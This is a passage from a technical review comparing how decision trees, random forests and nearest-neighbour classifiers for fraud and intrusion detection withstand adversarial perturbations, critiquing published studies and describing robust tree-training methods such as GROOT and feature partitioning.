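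Roy measured the combined effect on ten kinds of model, each trained on 15 random splits of the telephone data. Applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.86 for the random forest and from 0.52 to 0.81 for the single tree. Applying class weights or rescaling the features before the split made almost no difference.

Roy attributes the inflation to how SMOTE constructs its records, but the changed class mix accounts for some of it. A model with precision and recall of 0.60 on the original data, where 26.5% of customers left, would have an F1 of about 0.69 on a balanced test set without any leakage. That would explain roughly nine of the forest's 26 points. The comparison with class weights can't separate the two causes, because class weights neither create records nor change the mix. But ROC-AUC also rose, and it doesn't depend on the mix because it is the probability that a random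 positive record scores higher than a random negative one, so the changed mix can't be the whole explanation.

Oversampling before splitting the data may be a common mistake. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey, describes more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed once researchers split the data first. Of 71 papers on oversampling methods, only 34 state that resampling was confined to the training data, and 36 do not specify. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) uses a deliberately flawed card-fraud detector, with SMOTE applied before the split, to show how leakage can affect results more than the choice of algorithm.

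Recall under attack is probably inflated as well. Synthetic test frauds lie between real ones, often well inside the region the model flags, so an attacker has to move them further to evade detection than they would many real frauds.

### Whether balancing makes the rare class harder to disguise

The two-feature example shows why the answer may differ between trees and nearest neighbours. Its training data contain two frauds, at (0.80, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.90). Copying each of them once, or adding one synthetic fraud halfway between them, changes the smallest successful ℓ2 attack on x as follows:

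| Training data | Tree | 1-NN | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| Each fraud copied once | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.230 |
| One synthetic fraud added | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.214 |

The tree's threshold depends on the highest legitimate value of feature 1 and the lowest fraudulent one. Copying records or weighting the classes changes neither value. SMOTE doesn't change them here either, because it creates records between two existing frauds, and their values are never lower than both. Where the classes overlap, balancing may lead the tree to choose different splits.

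Copying the fraud records doesn't change 1-NN's predictions, because each copy sits at the same point as its original, but it gives each fraud two votes in 3-NN. The synthetic record helps both classifiers, though it happens to land exactly on x, which is unusually favourable. It also raises the number of fraud records to three, so a classifier with k = 5 can now flag x.

These gains come from enlarging the region labelled as fraud, which then includes more legitimate payments. Any comparison should therefore hold the false-positive rate constant, particularly when it involves class weights. A leaf with one fraud and nine legitimate records gives a fraud probability of 0.10, and giving frauds a weight of nine raises it to 0.50. If the tree's splits stay the same, the weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the attack would be no harder at an equal false-positive rate.

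Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how far balancing shifts the probabilities that forests and boosted trees produce. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Over five datasets, it was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with random undersampling, which discards majority records. On one dataset with 70 majority records for every minority one, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because it left only about 50 training records. A cut-off of 0.2 can therefore correspond to different actual frequencies in two versions of the same forest, so the tester has to find a new threshold on validation data each time the balancing changes.

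There is little direct evidence on how balancing the training data affects classifiers under attack. Raj and colleagues gave their forest extra copies of minority records as well as class weights, and its performance still collapsed under attack. *Foe for Fraud* used SMOTE, and its forest missed 34 of 36 altered frauds. Neither study trained a forest without balancing, so the results don't show what effect balancing had. Roy and Liu compared balancing methods, but only on unaltered records, and neither tested kNN. A tester can measure that effect on a particular dataset by training each classifier with and without balancing, matching the false-positive rates of the two versions, and attacking both using the same real frauds.

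### Robustness just beyond the test records

Calzavara and colleagues showed with a small tree how much robustness can depend on the exact test records, and they also measured this on real data. They moved every test record by a small random amount and repeated this 100 times. For a seven-tree forest on diabetes data, with moves of up to 0.04 per feature, the share of records that the forest classified correctly under every allowed attack ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%. Accuracy varied less, from 68.8% to 72.7%.

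Resilience, a stricter measure than robustness, also covers a small neighbourhood of each test record, and it can be much lower. On the sensorless dataset, a single tree with five levels of splits had 100% accuracy and 93.3% robustness, but only about 40% resilience. A forest of nine trees had 99.2% robustness and between 90.5% and 94.2% resilience.

The method maps the parts of feature space where no allowed attack can change the prediction, which can take a lot of computation. On the diabetes data, using 20 processor threads, this took seconds for a forest of nine trees and about 16 minutes for a forest of 17, even with only three levels of splits. Preliminary tests on images with 784 features suggested that the method may not scale. The map depends only on the model, so the tester can reuse it for new test sets, and stopping the mapping early still gives a valid lower bound on resilience.

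Resilience takes less computation to measure when the attacker can change every feature by up to δ and the neighbourhood covers changes of up to ε in every feature. A correctly classified record is then resilient exactly when no change of up to δ + ε alters its prediction, because the attacker can reach any neighbour in steps of at most δ that stay within the neighbourhood. If the record is resilient, none of these steps changes the prediction, so all the neighbours share it, as does everything within δ of them. An ordinary exact search with a budget of δ + ε therefore measures resilience. For frauds, the plot of recall against ε already shows the result, at δ + ε on the horizontal axis.

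If some features are immutable, the neighbours can still differ in those features, so the two tests are no longer equivalent. A record that passes the search with the wider limits is still certain to be resilient, but some resilient records will fail it. Either way, the tester must choose the size of the neighbourhood, which depends on how the features are scaled, just as the attacker's budget does.

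## Which of the three holds up best, and why published comparisons disagree

None of the three classifiers holds up best against every kind of change, and their ranking can reverse within a single study when the attacker alters a different field. Published comparisons also differ in which features the attacker can change, which records they alter and which attacks they use. Some contain errors that explain part of the disagreement, and few include kNN. An early paper, *Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2021), compared several classifiers on financial tables and examined their sensitivity to changes in individual columns. Later results suggest that which column is changed matters at least as much as which classifier is used.

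### One study, a different winner for each field

*Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (August 2024) compares a forest, a tree and kNN directly. It has serious flaws, but it shows how much the ranking depends on which field is changed. The experimenters changed one field at a time, moving the time stamp, raising the value by a fixed percentage, or replacing the sender's or receiver's address with another from the dataset. The table gives recall on phishing when they changed every transaction, with one error in the paper's tables corrected.

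| Change | Forest | Tree | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Time stamp five minutes later | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Time stamp one hour later | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Time stamp one day later | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Value raised by a fixed percentage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Different sender | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Different receiver | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

A one-day shift hurt kNN most, cutting its accuracy from 94.5% to 83.4%, while the forest's fell from 98.8% to 95.0% and the tree's from 98.4% to 94.5%. The fixed change in value made the forest and the tree useless but barely affected kNN. With new receivers, kNN did best and the forest did worst. The paper concludes that the forest is more resilient than the other two, which fits the accuracy figures for the time shifts but little else in the table. It also calls kNN the most sensitive to address changes,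 although its results for receivers show the opposite.

The experimenters applied the same shift, or a random replacement, to every transaction instead of optimising an attack for each one. The results therefore show how much each classifier depends on a field, and a real attacker could do more damage. The sizes of the changes are also unclear. A random percentage change in value had almost no effect on any classifier, perhaps only because it was much smaller than the fixed change.

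The printed tables need checking before anyone relies on them. In the value table, the columns for phishing and harmless transactions appear to have been swapped. As printed, the forest found all 7,483 phishing transactions after the fixed change, but it made only 119 phishing predictions. At a precision of 0.96, about 114 of those were correct, which gives a recall of 1.5%. The time-stamp table lists 9,096 phishing predictions by kNN for every shift, but the reported precision and recall for the one-day shift imply about 5,660.

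The predictions in each of these tables add up to 23,472, the size of the whole dataset, so the test data probably included training records. This would make the results before the attack look too good. The effect may be especially strong for kNN, because an unaltered training record is its own nearest neighbour, and kNN loses that advantage once the attack changes the record.

The experimenters also used a second dataset of 71,250 transactions, 80% of them harmless. Before any attack, recall on phishing was 96.3% for the forest and 97.0% for the tree, but only 41.5% for kNN. After FGSM changed each transaction's value, time stamp and two fee-related fields, recall fell to 47.7% for the forest, 0.75% for the tree and zero for kNN. The paper does not explain where the gradient for FGSM came from or give the step size. The forest's lead over the tree could therefore reflect the choice of surrogate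 model as much as any difference in robustness.

Changing both address fields in this dataset gave all three classifiers an accuracy of exactly 80.22%. They had stopped flagging any transactions as phishing or scams, so their accuracy was about the share of harmless transactions. Changing all the features at once left the random forest at 95.8%. That can't be the worst case, since an attacker who can change every feature can choose to change only the addresses.

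### Two intrusion studies with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 attacked random forests that detect malicious network traffic. In June, Raj and colleagues reported that their forest collapsed under the smallest change they tested. In November, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found that its forest withstood changes nominally 20 times as large.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
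|---|---|---|
| Features | 30, including flow ID, ports and time stamp | 82, with identifiers, addresses, ports and time stamps removed |
| Features the attacker can change | All 30 | 42 |
| Unit of ε | Standard deviations | Standard deviations, after taking logarithms |
| Task | Choose among 12 classes | Flag attacks at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Records altered | All test traffic | Attack traffic only |
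| Attacks on the forest | Transferred from a neural network | Transferred, query-based, tree-aware and exact |
| Result | Accuracy falls from 99.98% to 26.8% at ε = 0.01 | At least 99.8% of attacks certified as detected at ε = 0.2 |

Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of a forest's decision boundaries. A tree splits at sharp thresholds, so a tiny change can send a record down a different branch, whereas a neural network's output changes smoothly. The LT-Attack distances showed that thresholds can lie very close to a record. But if this explanation were right, accuracy should keep falling as ε grows and more records cross a threshold. Instead, the forest's accuracy was 26.8% at ε = 0.01 and 26.6% at both 0.05 and 0.10.

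The kind of errors the forest made is also hard to explain this way. The attack altered harmless traffic to make the neural network misclassify it. If those changes had transferred to the forest, it should have raised many false alarms. Instead, its accuracy and weighted F1 are almost exactly those of a classifier that labels everything harmless.

Such a classifier would have an F1 of about 0.42 on harmless traffic and zero on every attack. The paper does report that only one category stayed above 0.4, but it identifies that category as brute-force attacks rather than harmless traffic. Swapped labels could explain the contradiction.

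A more likely cause of the collapse is a preprocessing mismatch, although nobody has tested this. If the forest was trained on raw features but received the altered records in standardised form, a packet size of 600 bytes might arrive as 0.4, below almost every threshold the forest had learned for that feature. Most records would then follow much the same branches whatever the value of ε, and the forest would give nearly all of them the same class. The paper describes standardising the features, so the mismatch would be a coding error.

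The forest may also have relied on identifiers and time stamps. If capture times have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations is about 14 minutes, which could move a connection out of the period when an attack was running. The flow ID is a label turned into an arbitrary number, so a small change can produce the ID of an unrelated connection. Reliance on these features would explain a sudden drop, but it doesn't explain as easily why larger changes did no further harm.

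As a control, the experimenters could pass unaltered records through the attack code with ε = 0, which would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy were still 26.8%, the fault would lie in the preprocessing. Raj and colleagues also planned a test with random noise, but they give no figures for the forest. Their "CLEVER" robustness score doesn't help, because they calculate it as the average distance between records of the same class, without using a classifier. Until someone runs such a control, the study only weakly supports its advice to use neural networks instead of forests.

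The November result is better supported because an exact search checked every allowed change. At ε = 0.2, an attacker could nearly double a typical feature, yet the search certified almost every attack connection it tested. The certificate assumes that 40 of the 82 features stay fixed. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* used traffic from the same benchmark, CIC-IDS2017, but let the attacker change every feature, and XGBoost was much easier to evade. At a budget of 0.30, the optimised attack's success rate was 38.5 points higher than that of random changes of the same size. In the November study, by contrast, XGBoost detected at least 99.3% of attacks at 0.5. The two studies also scaled the features differently, so the fixed features may not explain the whole gap.

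### Robust to altered attacks, but not to new ones

The November study also tested whether a model's robustness to altered attacks predicts how well it detects new ones. The experimenter removed one family of attacks from the training data, retrained each model, and measured what share of that family it detected at the same 1% false-positive rate.

| Family missing from training | Test connections | Forest | XGBoost |
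|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average over families | | 76.2% | 40.2% |

The forest and XGBoost were equally robust to altered attacks, but the forest detected nearly twice as much of the unseen traffic. It still missed about half of the port scans, and its results depended heavily on the sample of training data. It detected 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs, but only 23% to 26% in the other three.

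The gap in detection between altered and new attacks persisted when the test traffic came from later in the recording than the training traffic. The forest then detected 98.5% of known attacks under the strongest perturbation tested and 69.6% of unseen ones. On a second dataset, it detected 99.8% and 83.3%. Likewise, a fraud classifier that withstands disguised versions of known frauds may not catch a new scheme.

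### Forests against neural networks

A study of card fraud gives some support to the idea that forests resist attackers who control only a few fields. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program through repeated attempts, with a reward for each success. The program chose values for the fields it controlled, rather than looking for a small change to an existing fraud, and submitted the payment. Its only feedback was whether the payment went through.

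Every attempt counted towards the result, because a real fraudster could lose a card after a failed one. The table shows the share of payments that got through.

| Data | What the attacker controls | Forest, first 300 | Forest, first 4,000 | Neural network, first 300 | Neural network, first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic payments | Every feature | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Synthetic payments | Nothing based on customer or terminal history, which is also hidden | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |
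| Public card data | Every feature | 87% | 91% | 87% | 93% |
| Public card data | A quarter of the features | 48% | 69% | 88% | 96% |

On the synthetic payments, the forest and the neural network detected almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%, so about 18% would get past the forest without any attack. When the attacker could not control or see the histories, 4,000 attempts raised that share to only 28%, compared with 97% for the network. When the attacker controlled every feature of the public card data, the two models were almost equally easy to fool. The forest's advantage therefore depended on the features the attacker could not control, as it may have done in the November intrusion study.

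Lunghi and colleagues balanced the datasets so that half the payments were fraudulent. Their reported precision and recall imply that the forest wrongly flagged about 4% of legitimate synthetic payments. A bank that could not tolerate so many false alarms would have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would make evasion easier. They also had to choose at random which of the anonymised features in the public card data the attacker controlled. They did not test kNN or individual decision trees.

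In *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), the random forest appears more robust than the deep neural network if we compare accuracy, but the ranking changes if we work out how many attacks each model detected. Under attack on CIC-IDS2017 traffic, the undefended forest had an accuracy of 79.5% and the deep neural network 72.0%, the opposite order to the one Raj and colleagues found in the same month.

The paper's figures are enough to do this. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test records. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, had an accuracy of 86.5% and a weighted precision of 74.8%, which is 0.865 squared. That is exactly what a classifier gets when it gives every record the label of the larger class. The test set would then contain 173 records of that class, presumably harmless traffic, and 27 attacks. The following counts reproduce the paper's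 accuracy, precision and F1 to the last printed digit:

| Model under attack | Accuracy | Attacks detected, of 27 | False alarms, of 173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 0 | 1 |
| The paper's defended system | 84.5% | 0 | 4 |
| Forest | 79.5% | 6 | 20 |
| Deep neural network | 72.0% | 11 | 40 |

The neural network had the lowest accuracy. It detected the most attacks but raised twice as many false alarms as the forest. The defended system, which the paper presents as an improvement, detected no attacks. These results can't show whether the forest or the network is more robust, because there were so few attacks and the false-positive rates were so different.

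### Recent comparisons that include kNN

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) compared models on 27 tabular datasets and found that kNN could come first or last depending on the limits placed on the attack. The paper comes from the company Howso, and one of the models tested was Howso's own software, which, like kNN, is based on similar stored records. The attack followed the region-based method of Yang and colleagues. It kept each altered record within a region defined by the most similar training records, using one such record in the tighter version and three in the looser one. The table gives average accuracy.

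| Model | No attack | Tighter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 79.6% | 75.7% | 43.6% |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| XGBoost | 83.4% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |

kNN had the highest accuracy of all the models, including Howso's, under the tighter limit and the lowest under the looser one. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but three similar records may let the attack move a record among several neighbours and so change the kNN vote. Testing under only one limit would have led to the wrong conclusion about kNN. The experiment did not include a random forest, and average accuracy doesn't show what happened to rare classes.

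In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026), Meymani and Razavi-Far tested all three classifiers on malware data with 16 classes. Their evasion test added the same number to every standardised feature of every record. They tried 1,000 numbers within the perturbation budget and chose the one that most increased the average loss across several models. They then measured how much the damage shrank when they reduced the number of features.

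These results don't show which classifier was the most robust, because they give only the change in damage. A reduction of 20 points could mean that accuracy loss fell from 50 points to 30, or from 25 to 5. They do show that preprocessing affects how well kNN withstands the attack. Principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted combinations, made kNN lose much more accuracy. Keeping only the features that carried the most information about the class made it lose less.

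### Why the classifiers fail differently

All three classifiers divide feature space into regions and predict one class in each, but they differ in how changing a feature's value moves a record from one region to another.

A single decision tree checks a record against only a few thresholds, and a change to the record can alter the prediction only if it crosses one of them. A tiny change that crosses a threshold can reverse the decision, even if a much larger one that stops just short would have no effect. A tree can therefore look very robust in one test and fail badly in another that changes a different feature.

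A forest spreads the decision over many such thresholds. Suppose the attacker has to change 40 votes. If altering any one field changes at most ten votes, the attacker has to alter at least four fields, but if altering the amount alone can flip 40 trees, one field is enough. The number of trees matters less than whether they rely on different fields. In the Ethereum study, the change in value reduced recall to 2% for both the forest and the single tree, which suggests that most of the forest's trees relied on the value.

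A forest can also depend on fields that a single tree ignores, because the best feature is not available at every split. This may be why new receivers hurt the forest more than the tree, although the experimenters did not check which features either model used.

With kNN, by contrast, small changes to many fields add up, and the effect of changing one field is proportional to how much the stored records differ on it.

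This may explain the odd kNN results in the Ethereum study, which does not mention rescaling. Suppose that a stored fraud and a stored legitimate record differ by one day (86,400 seconds) in time stamp and by one unit of currency in value. kNN compares a payment's squared distances to the two records. Moving the payment's time stamp by an hour can change the difference between these squared distances by about 622 million, while changing its value by one unit changes it by 2. A kNN classifier using unscaled features would therefore be very sensitive to time and almost unaffected by value.

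The reported counts fit this explanation. After the fixed change in value, kNN made 8,279 phishing predictions instead of 8,280. If the explanation is correct, kNN resisted the attack only because it did not use the value, so it would also miss frauds that stand out by their value alone.

The table summarises what to expect from each kind of change. It combines geometric reasoning with experimental results, so it is a guide to what to test rather than a measured ranking.

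| Kind of change | Single tree | Random forest | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change to one field that many rules use | Often fails once the value crosses a threshold | Fails if enough trees rely on that field | Depends on the field's scale |
| Small changes to many fields | Fails only if a change crosses a threshold that matters | Can fail if different fields flip different trees | Often the most exposed, because the changes add up |
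| Change to a field unrelated to fraud | Usually no effect | Usually affects few trees | Can change the neighbours if the field is on a large scale |
| Switch between one-hot categories | No effect unless a rule uses the category | Affects the trees that use it | Can replace most of the neighbours |
| Random changes to many fields | May cross a nearby threshold by chance | Scattered votes absorb some of them | Many of the effects cancel out |

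A tester can often predict the ranking on a dataset by comparing the fields each classifier relies on with the fields the attacker can change. If a forest detects fraud mainly from account history, and kNN mainly from the device and the amount, an attacker who can change only the device and the amount will probably fool kNN more easily. If both rely on the same few fields, replacing one with the other may barely improve robustness.

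### Checking a published comparison

Most of the problems above are visible from the paper alone. Before relying on a ranking, a reader should check the following:

- Look at which features the attacker can change. A result that depends on changing flow IDs, time stamps or the bank's own records may say little about a real attacker.
- Convert ε into euros, minutes or packets for a few important fields, since the same number can mean very different changes in two studies.
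- Find out whether the experimenters altered only the frauds. If they altered legitimate records too, the drop in accuracy may consist mainly of false alarms.
- Compare the attacks used on each model. The July 2026 comparison by Rajhans and Khawarev showed that one unsuitable attack can make the weaker model look stronger.
- Look for controls, especially random changes of the same size and unaltered records that have passed through the attack code. A collapse that stays the same at every ε is a warning sign.
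- Check that the models had similar false-positive rates before the attack and that their thresholds stayed fixed during it.
- Compare accuracy with the share of the largest class. If they are nearly equal, the model may have stopped detecting anything.
- Multiply the number of positive predictions by precision, then divide by the number of real positives. The result should match the reported recall.
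- Add up the predictions. If the total equals the whole dataset, the test probably included training records.
- Look for the size of the successful changes. Without it, success rates like those of Kazoom and colleagues can't show which model was harder to fool.
- For kNN, find the value of k, the scaling and the way categories became numbers, because changing any of these produces a different classifier.
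- Count the frauds in the test set and check whether the ranking holds over several training runs.
- Treat results on new kinds of fraud separately from results on altered versions of known fraud.

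## Training trees, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to resist perturbation

Most of the classifiers compared so far were trained without accounting for an attacker. A bank can also train a classifier to withstand altered records, which can make the smallest change that evades it several times larger. The classifier then usually performs worse on unaltered payments. When fraud is rare, this may mean more missed frauds or more false alarms.

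### Scoring a split by its worst case

Ordinary tree training chooses splits that separate the training records as they stand. Robust splitting assumes that an attacker can push any record within ε of a threshold to the other side, and chooses the split that does best after the most damaging of these moves.

Many tree-training algorithms score a split by its Gini impurity. For a group in which the two classes have shares p and q, the impurity is 1 − p² − q², which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes, so lower is better. The table lists the scores of two thresholds on feature 1 of the two-feature example, with ε = 0.10.

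| Threshold | Below it | Above it | Clean score | Worst case if frauds move | Worst case if both classes move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 6 legitimate | 2 frauds | 0 | 0.214 | 0.333 |
| 0.55 | 5 legitimate | 2 frauds, 1 legitimate | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.250 |

With the threshold at 0.65, the fraud whose feature 1 is 0.70 can drop to 0.60 and join the six legitimate records. That group's impurity becomes 1 − (6/7)² − (1/7)² = 0.245, or 0.214 after weighting by 7/8. With the threshold at 0.55, neither fraud can cross it. Robust splitting therefore selects 0.55, although 0.65 separates the clean data perfectly. To evade the new tree, the attacker has to lower feature 1 of x by 0.20 instead of 0.10, but the tree now wrongly flags the legitimate record at (0.60, 0.40).

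Sometimes the extra robustness has little downside. If ε is 0.08, the lower fraud can only reach 0.62, so any threshold from 0.60 to just under 0.62 separates the classes perfectly under attack. Ordinary training puts the threshold halfway between the classes, at 0.65, where the same fraud could cross it. The lower threshold leaves a thinner margin for honest customers, and a new payment slightly above 0.60 could trigger an alert.

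Finding the worst case takes a lot of computation when many records lie near the threshold, because 30 movable records have more than a billion possible arrangements. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) check only four arrangements: no record moves, all movable records go left, all go right, or all swap sides. In the example, these four happen to include the worst case for both thresholds.

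GROOT, the algorithm that Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced, replaces the search with a formula. A split is least informative when frauds make up the same share of both groups. If only frauds move, the number of movable frauds that the attacker should place on the left is

(L₀ × (R₁ + I₁) − L₁ × R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

where L₀ and R₀ are the legitimate records on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ are the frauds that cannot cross, and I₁ is the number that can. At the 0.65 threshold this gives (6 × 2 − 0) / 6 = 2. Only one fraud can cross, so the attacker moves that one. GROOT also accepts a separate limit for each feature and direction, and a setting for the share of frauds that the bank expects attackers to disguise.

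| Method | What it optimises | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-case shortcut | Approximate worst-case score of each split | A small, constant amount of extra work per threshold |
| GROOT | Worst-case Gini score of each split | Grows with the number of records n as n log n, like an ordinary tree |
| TREANT | The tree's loss under attack, for an attacker described by rules and a budget | Grows with n² and exponentially with the number of rules |
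| Optimal robust tree | Training errors under attack, with all the splits chosen together | Needs a solver, so it suits only small trees and modest datasets |

The first two methods choose one split at a time, so an early split can make later ones worse. An optimal tree avoids this, but it is optimal only for the training records and the specified attacker.

### What robust splitting gains and costs

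Vos and Verwer trained single trees up to four splits deep on 14 datasets and let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. All the methods scored well before the attack. Under attack, average accuracy was about 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for both GROOT and TREANT, with the four-case shortcut about two points below those two. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT on average.

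Results on individual datasets differ widely from the average. On spam data, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34% to 87%. Robust training brought no gain on two datasets, one about blood donors and one about breast cancer surgery. Vos and Verwer suggest that records in these two datasets already differ by more than 0.1 on the useful features. But ordinary trees scored 77% on the donors and 72% on the patients, while always predicting the larger class would score 76% and 74%, so robust training had little predictive skill to protect. On data about climate simulation crashes, TREANT scored 91.5%, the same as always predicting no crash.

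Chen and colleagues used the exact attack on single trees and found that robust training made the minimum change needed to alter a prediction much larger. On a diabetes dataset, the average minimum change rose from 0.060 to 0.203, while clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. On breast cancer data, the average rose from 0.173 to 0.463 and accuracy hardly changed. Their random forests lost less accuracy on the diabetes data, with a drop of less than one percentage point as the average rose from 0.072 to 0.154.

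Adding trees can increase accuracy while making an ensemble easier to fool. Chen and colleagues measured this for boosted trees on covtype, a land-cover dataset with seven classes:

| Trees | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: average change needed | Robust: accuracy | Robust: average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.066 | 0.775 | 0.125 |
| 60 | 0.865 | 0.062 | 0.832 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.060 | 0.858 | 0.079 |
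| 200 | 0.930 | 0.055 | 0.894 | 0.073 |

With 20 trees, robust training almost doubles the average change needed to alter a prediction. The increase is smaller between models of equal accuracy. The robust model with 200 trees and the ordinary one with 100 are both about 89% accurate, and altering the robust model's predictions takes changes about a fifth larger. The changes were measured with a label-query attack, so the true minimums may be smaller.

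### Eight methods on the same data

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (July 2025) tuned eight kinds of tree ensemble for clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and checked the results with an exact solver. The table shows seven of them on card fraud data, radar signals (Ionosphere) and German loan applications. The arrows run from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack.

| Method | Card fraud | Training time, card fraud | Radar signals | German loans |
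|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% → 10% | 0.3 s | 92% → 83% | 73% → 70% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% → 3% | 2.2 s | 85% → 80% | 69% → 66% |
| GROOT forest | 77% → 76% | 2.5 s | 94% → 92% | 70% → 69% |
| Forest with four-case shortcut | 76% → 73% | 2.2 s | 94% → 88% | 74% → 71% |
| Boosted trees with four-case shortcut | 74% → 41% | 3.1 s | 91% → 80% | 73% → 70% |
| Robust Boost | 78% → 78% | 2,823 s | 92% → 90% | 73% → 72% |
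| TREANT forest | did not finish | over the limit | 91% → 88% | 69% → 66% |

The GROOT forest and the forest with the four-case shortcut give the best results for the time they take to train. Robust Boost, which gives boosted trees provable protection, did slightly better on the fraud data but took about a thousand times as long to train. On the radar signals, TREANT took 2,905 seconds to train and GROOT took about half a second. Verifying the two fast robust forests with the exact solver, however, took 10 to 100 times as long as training them.

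The fraud results look almost too good and need careful interpretation. The study warns that a model can seem robust by mostly predicting the larger class, but it doesn't report recall, so we can't tell how many frauds the robust forests caught. On the German loan data, GROOT's clean accuracy of 70% is what a bank would get by accepting every applicant.

The budget for the fraud data was also tiny, at 0.00015. The experimenters chose it so that an attack would flip about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but in this comparison the attack flipped 87% of them. They do not explain the difference. They also used label encoding for categories, which has the problems described earlier.

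Robust training isn't always necessary. On the loans and on census data, ordinary forests whose settings were tuned for robustness did about as well as robustly trained ones. Tree depth is a sensible setting to tune first, because deeper ordinary forests were easier to fool on the larger datasets, while the number of trees made little difference. But limiting depth doesn't fully replace robust training. On images of digits, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary boosted trees of any depth were much easier to fool than robust ones.

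### Separate limits for cheap and expensive features

Using a single ε for every feature trains the model against changes that no attacker would make. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* gives each feature one limit for increases and another for decreases, with wider limits where an attacker can change the feature more easily. During training, the algorithm goes one at a time through the records that could cross a threshold and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. On four benchmark datasets, this method found a more damaging arrangement than the four-case shortcut at 88% to nearly 100% of splits.

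The main test used 25 features of links posted on Twitter, some of which cost a spammer more to change than others. A spammer can cheaply use more domain names, but has to pay for extra servers to host the linked pages. The table compares five boosted models. Accuracy, false positives and attack cost come from the study. Recall is calculated using the study's class counts, and precision assumes that 1% of links are malicious, compared with 44% in the actual test set.

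| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1% malicious | Cost of evasion, ordinary model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 53% | 1 |
| Same limit (0.03) for every feature | 96.6% | 5.49% | 99.2% | 15% | 8.0 |
| Cost-based, narrow limits | 98.2% | 2.05% | 98.6% | 33% | 9.9 |
| Cost-based, wider limits | 96.5% | 4.09% | 97.3% | 19% | 10.6 |
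| Cost-based, widest limits | 93.9% | 9.62% | 98.3% | 9% | 3.4 |

The study's headline result is the 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, but the model with narrow limits looks more attractive for a fraud team because it achieves almost the same increase with half the false positives. With the widest limits, which allow for a stronger attacker in training, the cost of evasion fell back sharply and nearly a tenth of harmless links triggered alerts. The robust models also had 150 trees up to 24 splits deep, while the ordinary model had 30 trees up to eight splits deep, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

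The same algorithm did less well when all features had the same limit. Its ijcnn1 forest was 92% accurate, but 90% of the data is negative and the forest missed most of the rare class. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.749. On RNA sequences, the forest's average minimum change rose from 0.033 to 0.068, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.4%. Given the false-positive rates, recall must have fallen from about 96% to 80%.

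Some of the lost recall may be recoverable. The RNA forest ranked records almost as well as one trained with the four-case shortcut, which suggests that the standard cut-off of 0.5 no longer suited its scores. A bank that adopts robust training should therefore reset the cut-off before judging the result.

### Splitting the features among the trees

Robust splitting helps against small changes to many features, but it protects less against a fraudster who can replace one or two fields entirely. To address this, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) let only a minority of the trees use any given feature (*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*).

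If the attacker can change b features, the algorithm divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each group. Changing b features can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 trees, a majority, are unaffected. The algorithm repeats this with new random divisions until the forest has about a hundred trees, and a majority of the trees in each round is unaffected.

An untouched majority does not guarantee a correct answer. With b = 2 there are five trees per round, and if one of them is already wrong, an attacker who fools two others wins the vote by three to two. Each tree also sees fewer features, so it makes more mistakes of its own. The results on spam emails, which have 57 features, show both effects:

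| Forest | No attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Each tree sees a random fifth of the features | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Partitioned for b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
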